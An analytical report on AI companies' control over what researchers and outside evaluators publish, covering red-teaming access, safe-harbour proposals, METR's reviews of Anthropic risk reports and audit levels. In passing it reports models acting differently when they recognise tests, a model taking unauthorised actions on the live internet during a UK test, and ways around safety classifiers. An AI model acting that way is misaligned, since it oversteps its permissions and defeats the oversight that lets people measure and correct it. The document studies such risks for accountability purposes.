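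The link between publication rules and departures from Google is weak. Five current and former employees told *Fortune* that people were leaving because of generous offers from rivals, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. They did not mention publication rules, although one former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Scientists who mainly wanted the freedom to publish would more likely have gone to universities.

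DeepMind staff may also be afraid to speak. In November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that many of their contracts ban them from disparaging the company, even after they leave. Two employees told the newspaper that dozens of colleagues had joined a discussion group about the ban (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Google said it did not plan to enforce the ban against former staff and had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, the company has started leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

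British law already overrides such clauses when a worker makes a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but a complaint about a blocked paper might not qualify. The clause also makes it hard to tell how many workers have complaints. If seven people talk to a newspaper, they may be the only ones with a complaint, or others may have stayed silent because of the risk.

The best-known dispute took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the costs and biases of large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots". Google told the staff authors to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Gebru set conditions for doing so, and Google ended Gebru's employment, which Gebru called a firing and Google called a resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had arrived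 too late for internal review and ignored relevant work. A peer-reviewed conference published the paper the next year. This case is much better documented than the recent ones because the main participants gave their names and both sides published their arguments.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported a dispute at OpenAI over research on AI's economic effects. Four people close to the situation said that the company had become reluctant to publish negative findings, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two members of the economic research team had left, and *WIRED* named one of them as Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. According to *WIRED*'s sources, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham wrote in a farewell message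 that the team was torn between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

*WIRED* also saw a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. He could have meant that OpenAI should fix problems as well as study them, or that its researchers should be careful about what they publish. The message confirms a disagreement, but doesn't show that anyone blocked a particular paper.

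OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. OpenAI also lists on its website outside economists who join the team part-time and lead their own projects. But a company can hire more economists and still withhold findings it dislikes, so the expansion doesn't disprove the accusation.

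According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. This reporting line is awkward for a research team, whether or not Lehane has ever interfered.

A *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun in spring 2026 was more specific. As Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, recounts, several anonymous sources told Sun that Lehane had stopped or sidelined research on five subjects:

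- the environmental effects of AI
- the gender gap among ChatGPT users
- differences between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT influences people's choice of career
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane answered on the record: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

Every research team turns down projects, and long-run forecasts about such a new technology would be very uncertain. A study of who uses ChatGPT is harder to dismiss as too theoretical, because OpenAI has the data. The company had already published some of it in a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and others, which found that the gender gap among users had largely closed. That finding was good news for OpenAI, so its publication does not show whether the company would have published the opposite result.

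Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and left in October 2024, made an earlier complaint. Brundage wrote publicly that so many people reviewed the company's publications that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". Meyer (2024) notes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the post was not hostile and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had commented on a draft. Brundage therefore seems a credible witness. OpenAI offered money, computing credits and early access to models for Brundage's future work, but Brundage had not decided whether to accept because the support might compromise that work's independence.

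These accounts make it likely that concern for OpenAI's image has affected what its researchers publish, but nobody outside the company can say how often. Google, OpenAI and their competitors could answer that question by publishing the number of papers their staff proposed each year, the number that managers delayed or refused, and the reasons.

### Why companies hold research back

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a successful idea spares rivals the expense of testing the ones that failed. In 2017, Google researchers published a peer-reviewed paper on the transformer, a new design for language models, with enough detail for anyone to use it. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design and became one of Google's most dangerous competitors. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher who told the *Financial Times*,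 "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ..." The researcher may have meant this as a complaint, but many shareholders would ask why Google didn't become more secretive sooner.

Others benefit when a company publishes its methods, but those benefits don't fund the company's next experiment. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI start-up Iris.ai, warned that under the new rules DeepMind would be less likely to release something as useful as AlphaFold. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* also says that growing secrecy has slowed the exchange of ideas between companies.

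Some details would also help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for not sharing everything relevant to safety. Another is that information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of safety classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. Someone who studies a classifier closely may learn how to get around it.

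Companies can also fairly say that conference review is too slow for a product launch and that they already publish more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, wrote more than sixty pages on the risk of misalignment without being legally required to. If a company gets bad headlines for each problem it admits while a more secretive rival gets none, the company has a reason to admit fewer next time. Critics who treat every admission as a scandal strengthen that incentive.

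But these reasons justify withholding methods much better than withholding results, since an estimate of how many jobs AI will replace is of little use to a rival or a hacker. In most such cases the company could publish the result and keep the method private. The phrase "commercially sensitive" can cover results as well as methods, because a bad safety result may scare away customers. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two a company has withheld without seeing the material.

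### What outside testing costs

Outside researchers can avoid a company's publication rules by testing its public product, but safety tests often look like misuse. To find out whether a model will help someone build a bomb, a researcher has to ask it many times how to build one. The company may not be able to tell the researcher from an attacker, and may close the account.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or use collections of prompts for attacking language models. One participant said OpenAI had cut off their whole lab's access after flagging its work as a violation of the terms of use. The lab's work required generating harmful text, so OpenAI may have been applying its rules correctly.

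We can't estimate how often outside testers lose access from one ban among 22 people. The interviews were mainly about how people build and judge these collections, so other participants may have lost access without mentioning it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also first invited the people whose work had the most downloads, stars and citations, and someone who gave up after a ban was unlikely to be on that list. Measuring the rate would require asking a broad sample of outside testers, including those who had abandoned a project, whether they had lost access or changed a test for fear of losing it.

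At least one researcher has described a ban under his own name. In early 2024 the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney had closed his accounts after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from famous films almost exactly. The company also added a warning to its terms that it would seek money from users whose copyright violations cost it money. His examples were public and others could repeat them, so they were much stronger evidence than his word alone.

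Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress did not write either law with AI safety tests in mind, so researchers who defeat a model's safeguards cannot be sure that the laws don't apply to them. The US Copyright Office rejected an exemption for such research in 2024, partly because the main obstacles were the companies' own rules and account bans. Most of the known cases in AI do involve closed accounts.

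Critics can face legal costs even if they have broken no rule. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its court case against Elon Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits, said insurers then refused to cover the group. The nonprofits had mostly criticised OpenAI's corporate plans rather than its test results, but a subpoena would be just as expensive for a small group of evaluators.

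The most ordinary obstacle is the price of running the model. Suppose that a company charges an average of $5 per million tokens:

| Test of one model | Runs | Tokens per run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short questions, five times each | 5,000 | 5,000 | $125 |
| 100 long tasks, six times each | 600 | 10 million | $30,000 |
| The same tasks with a larger budget | 600 | 100 million | $300,000 |

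A student can afford the first test, but researchers can learn little from it about a model that works on its own for hours. The UK's AI Security Institute used the larger budgets in its cyberattack exercises, where the extra tokens made a big difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers free credits, but when OpenAI's programme began, it usually offered at most $1,000, which would pay for one-thirtieth of the second test.

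A company can also withdraw a model before a study is finished. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a coding model that about a hundred papers had relied on. After researchers complained, the company kept it available to them through its access programme. Otherwise, nobody could have repeated the experiments in those papers. Open weights remove this risk, since a researcher can keep a copy.

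### The safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies make two promises to outside researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect the same people from losing their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

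Meta and Anthropic already had legal protections for good-faith research in 2024, but each reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith. A researcher who had just embarrassed the company would then have to rely on its goodwill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* says the most important condition of the legal promise is that this decision should not be at the company's sole discretion.

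The technical promise is harder to keep, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal. Approval in advance would protect a doctoral student at a well-known university better than an amateur, and amateurs find many of the flaws. Anyone could appeal, but a study with a deadline may end before anyone rules on the appeal.

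A company offering a safe harbour can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot make that promise for prosecutors or for the owner of a copyrighted film. The promise also does not give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records. It mainly removes risks from testing people can already do, which is still worthwhile because companies would give up very little.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety. Several companies now pay people who find ways around their safeguards, but sometimes require them to keep their findings confidential. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous biology questions. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering all their prompts and findings. Confidentiality makes sense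 for a working attack, but it means the public learns the results only if OpenAI publishes them.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a channel at each company for reports of any flaw (not just security holes), and a central body to pass reports on to other developers. The central body would help because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell.

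In 2023, researchers extracted more than 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT for about $200. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing. Within days of publication, ChatGPT began to warn users who tried the researchers' prompt that it might violate the terms of use. The warning may have protected people whose personal data was in the training set, but it also meant that anyone who tried to repeat the experiment risked losing their account.

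### Who controls what evaluators publish

Outsiders who work with a company's permission have more to lose by offending it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that evaluators may also narrow their tests or soften their conclusions to avoid legal risk, and that agreements should protect them from liability for work within the agreed scope.

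In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said that the companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

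Stan reports that both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new evaluators need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large.

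Anthropic's answer confirms the most important part of the allegation as it applies to new evaluators. These evaluators are likely to make more mistakes, so it is reasonable for the company to check their facts. But they also have the greatest need for another invitation, and a right to approve the report goes well beyond checking facts. Anthropic could instead send corrections and let the evaluator decide whether to accept them.

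OpenAI's approach could instead hide the reasons for an evaluator's conclusions. A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information a company considers secret can be the same information an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For example, if an evaluator concludes that a model is dangerous because of how the company trained it, OpenAI could remove the description of the training and leave only the conclusion. Readers would know from a note about large cuts that something was missing, but not how much it mattered.

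The companies were also considering a rule against evaluators working inside two of them at once. The rule would make it harder for an evaluator to carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. It would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and prevent a team from comparing two companies' unreleased models at the same time.

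## Trials of outside review with access to company information

Companies have let a few outsiders see private evidence and publish their judgement of it. METR has done the most work of this kind. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it saw non-public material for at least four of them. METR could question Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic sometimes rewrote its report in response.

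### Two reviews of sabotage risk

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in the report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage, and they extended this conclusion to some future models.

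For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR could read the redacted passages. It also followed up on the arguments and obtained more evidence, in writing and in conversation. It had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. The rounds of revision that ended in METR's agreement probably improved the report, but they made METR's influence hard to see, because readers of the final text cannot tell which weak arguments Anthropic had repaired.

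METR dealt with this problem in its next review, which covered a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 and was published in March 2026. It reviewed the version of 11 February and Anthropic's revised version of 3 March separately, published both reviews, and advised readers to rely on the first. Journals seldom do anything similar. *Nature* publishes its referees' reports, but it doesn't normally publish the manuscript that the referees first criticised.

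Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report, including five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it had not released.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was to the tests for misalignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. For example, a model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. The company would then underestimate the rate of misbehaviour fivefold. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

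METR found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been on the market for weeks without a major incident. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the 3 March version, though not necessarily word for word.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR's May 2026 review was much harsher. It covered the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. The worry is that an AI system able to do research without people could advance a dangerous field, or AI itself, faster than anyone could manage. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D.

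METR's evaluators saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received more than two dozen answers to their questions, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. They also used private information from an earlier review.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. It also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

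Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The effect on the result was probably small. Suppose all 20 people in a survey say the model could not replace a researcher. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who would say it could is then 14%. That limit rises to 15% if only 19 people answered, and to 22% if the twentieth would have said yes. A group that small provides weak evidence even when the answers are counted correctly, so the mistake matters more as a sign of careless checking. Readers who see only a summary of a survey cannot catch such a mistake.

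METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether a model could automate research completely, when research could speed up a great deal before then. For example, if AI did 80% of the work in almost no time and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, research would go five times faster. A survey that covers only whether the model can replace a researcher could miss this speedup.

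METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because, since Opus 4.6 came out, its own tests had indicated that the model could not automate R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

METR's tests are good evidence. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, since a company that had automated part of its research might not disclose it. Both came three months after Anthropic decided to release the model, too late to inform that decision. If METR had reviewed the report before the release, it would presumably have had to say that the company had not made its case.

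A journal would normally send back a paper whose evidence did not support its conclusion, even if the referees thought the conclusion was true. But Anthropic's report was already public, and METR could only recommend changes. METR wanted a larger survey with finer answer options and different framing, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. As in March, METR reviewed both the original and an updated version, and told readers to refer to the original. The private version of Anthropic's next risk report contained figures that gave earlier warning, though METR's advice may not have been the reason.

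### Four companies at once

METR also tried a procedure that did not start from a company's own report. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, studying the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. It published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

METR tested internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence about how each company controlled its agents. It then wrote each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. They also received a draft as a courtesy.

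METR opened the public report by stating that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This safeguard takes little effort, and it is useful because readers can't judge from the gaps alone whether the missing material could change their minds.

A company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it. This made joining less risky and may have helped bring in four rivals, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its private report. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

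Other work for companies has been narrower. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's method for measuring the risks of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and later published its recommendations and what OpenAI had done about them. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI testing the systems that monitor internal agents, and found new weaknesses at both.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

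In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started. They had company computers and desks, and could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it could require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

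Since August, METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on this one question, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, or about 180 times the six hours that, by one estimate, go into reviewing a conference paper. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

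Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. It was therefore checking Anthropic's records, and could not rerun a test to find out whether a recorded score was wrong.

On 5 November METR published its results in two documents. Most of the team believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

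Part of the evidence was that a score combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and stressed how uncertain this was. Consistent with its criticism of staff surveys in May, it gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Even if each person were 12 times faster, they might still have to wait for the same training runs.

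### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

The second document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes that threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". METR's two findings are compatible, because an early warning has to come before the danger to be useful.

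Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

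Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, but it left out the doubt. The company therefore presented a very close call as a clear negative on a question that is important under its own policy. This omission is probably the best single argument for giving reviewers access, because no outside test of a public model could have revealed it.

The estimate for October supports little more than the conclusion that the July models had "plausibly crossed" the threshold. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, then AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, so the conclusion depends partly on whether the threshold counts the other causes. However, METR compared recent progress with a period when researchers already had some help from AI, so the speed-up over unassisted research would be larger.

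News reports conveyed less of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary left out that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks, which matters because research also involves deciding what is worth trying.

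### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company says the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

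METR reported Anthropic's reason for the cuts without endorsing it. The reason is believable, and anyone who worries about a race in AI should not want rivals to learn how to speed up. But only METR and Anthropic know whether the cuts also removed material that would have embarrassed the company.

METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It did so in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

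Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing. They still have to trust that METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR said this left them relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". From the published benchmark figures alone, a reader could conclude that progress had probably sped up, but not that it had doubled, since reasonable analyses put the speedup factor anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

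METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Another team might well have reached a different number from the same material, as NeurIPS committees often reached different decisions about the same paper. Anthropic could test this by showing the evidence to a second evaluator under the same terms, without publishing any more of it.

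Colleagues at METR can do only some of this checking because METR restricts access to information, which it sorts into six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Companies have reason to want such rules. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

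Earlier redactions had been much lighter. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had cut: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. The November assessment dealt with how a company does its research, the subject that outsiders most need access to learn about and that the company most wants to keep from competitors. Deeper access may therefore widen the gap between what evaluators know and what they can publish.

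Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about relying on private judgement. Cotra argued that "verifying" and "auditing" are premature when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company in private because they mostly agree on how to count money. Researchers still have to work out how to judge these risks, and they can't learn much from each other's judgements if they never see the evidence behind them.

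### Accenture and the government institutes

Anthropic gives access to SecureBio as well as METR, and in October it was in early talks with several other evaluators, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that access has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

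Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture despite saying in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month after the announcement, Anthropic said that an evaluator needs, among other things, to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company it evaluates. Accenture has another interest in Anthropic's success, because in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, which they help clients adopt. It would be strange to call this arrangement more independent than METR's, although a large firm can survive losing one customer more easily than a small one can.

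Government institutes have different incentives, since taxpayers fund them and their staff don't need the company's business. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both continually test Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic says they contribute national security expertise that it lacks. Less is public about how they decide what to publish.

At least one government test led to a public admission. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute told Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was testing it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, attributed it and another incident partly to its own security failures, and planned an independent review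 by METR.

### How this differs from a journal

| | Journal review | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | The editor | Anthropic, if METR agrees | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Usually nobody | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Anthropic, with Accenture investing too |
| What the reviewer sees | The manuscript, and any data or code the authors supply | Private reports, internal data and staff; since October 2026, most internal tools | Access like an employee's, with details still to settle |
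| Who controls publication of the review | The journal | METR, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | No public standard yet |
| Who can block release of the work | The editor | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |

*The last row leaves aside any powers that governments have.*

METR had eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal records, far more access than a journal's referees usually get. None of the referees of Google's chip-placement paper appears to have had comparable access to Google's records. But METR cannot delay a report as an editor can, so its influence depends on whether Anthropic is willing to make changes and how much attention the public pays to its criticism.

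Timing adds to this weakness, because METR published its November review sixteen weeks after the date of the models it judged. If research is now moving twice as fast as before, sixteen weeks brings as much progress as about seven months used to.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away.

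METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would have to turn down an audit. Scientific referees often know the authors too, but an editor who learns of a close friendship can pick someone else. In this case Anthropic picks the reviewer, and it has little reason to prefer one without such ties.

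METR's policy is to accept no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it says it lives on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. It does accept free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR used those it received for the November assessment mostly to analyse data. Tokens that an evaluator uses to check a company are much less of a temptation than cash, but METR would need a lot of money to replace them.

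Gyges also traces some of the donations back to people with a stake in Anthropic. The foundation Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, once supported the research centre where METR began. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof.

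Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He was one of the pilot report's four main authors, and METR, which reviewed the report in 2025, grew out of an organisation that Coefficient Giving funded. This does not mean that METR went easy on the report, but a journal editor would want to know about such a link between an author and a referee, and many would look for another referee.

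METR's policy commits it to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers discount a favourable review, but it doesn't show how large the discount should be.

Gyges is right about the comparison with banks. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, and the bank cannot ask the supervisor to leave. METR told reporters that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, so METR could not watch everything the company does even if it had the authority. But two and a half people were enough to investigate one question thoroughly and disagree with the company about it in public. Gyges also accuses Amodei of making the comparison to sabotage real regulation, but gives no evidence that this was his intention.

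Gyges wrote in September, before METR said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold. A captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave out that finding, or to accept "not yet by a factor of 2" as close enough. METR also does not seem to have lost access over its harsh review in May, since Anthropic let it see much more a few months later. In the simple model of an evaluator who wants to be invited back, this suggests that the penalty for criticism is smaller than one might fear.

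But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all four of these reviews. An honest evaluator would do the same if the risk really was low, so the agreement is little evidence either way about METR's independence. Anthropic could also quote a favourable verdict each time, even in May, when METR rejected most of the reasoning behind it. The company has yet to show how it would treat an evaluator who said publicly that one of its models was too dangerous to use.

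## Proposals and laws for independent review of company claims

METR could study Anthropic's records only because Anthropic let it. Researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed ways to make outside review more regular and less dependent on permission. The proposals differ mainly in how much reviewers could see and whether a company would face consequences if its claim turned out to be wrong.

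### Four levels of assurance

A company can call its model "audited" after a week of testing or a year of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable AI.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
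| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions left untested | No |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

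After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage, the first author, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. He said in *The Launch of AVERI* that "it doesn't make sense for companies to check their own homework". Some co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, that might do the audits.

To see what a higher level adds, suppose a company says its new model is too weak at planning virus experiments to help a beginner. Its evidence is that the model completes 12% of 200 test tasks, which is below the company's warning threshold of 20%.

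In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might get a few weeks with the model and a summary of the company's results. Suppose it repeats the company's test and the model completes 13% of the tasks, plus or minus five percentage points. The auditor can then say that this model, in this harness, stayed below the threshold, but it has to trust the company's word that nobody there has got a better result.

An AAL-2 auditor would also read internal records and interview staff. It might learn that another team had built a better harness, with which the same model completes 26% of the tasks, and that the managers who approved the release never saw this result. The published 12% was accurate, but the company's conclusion was wrong. An AAL-1 auditor could not discover this by repeating the original test.

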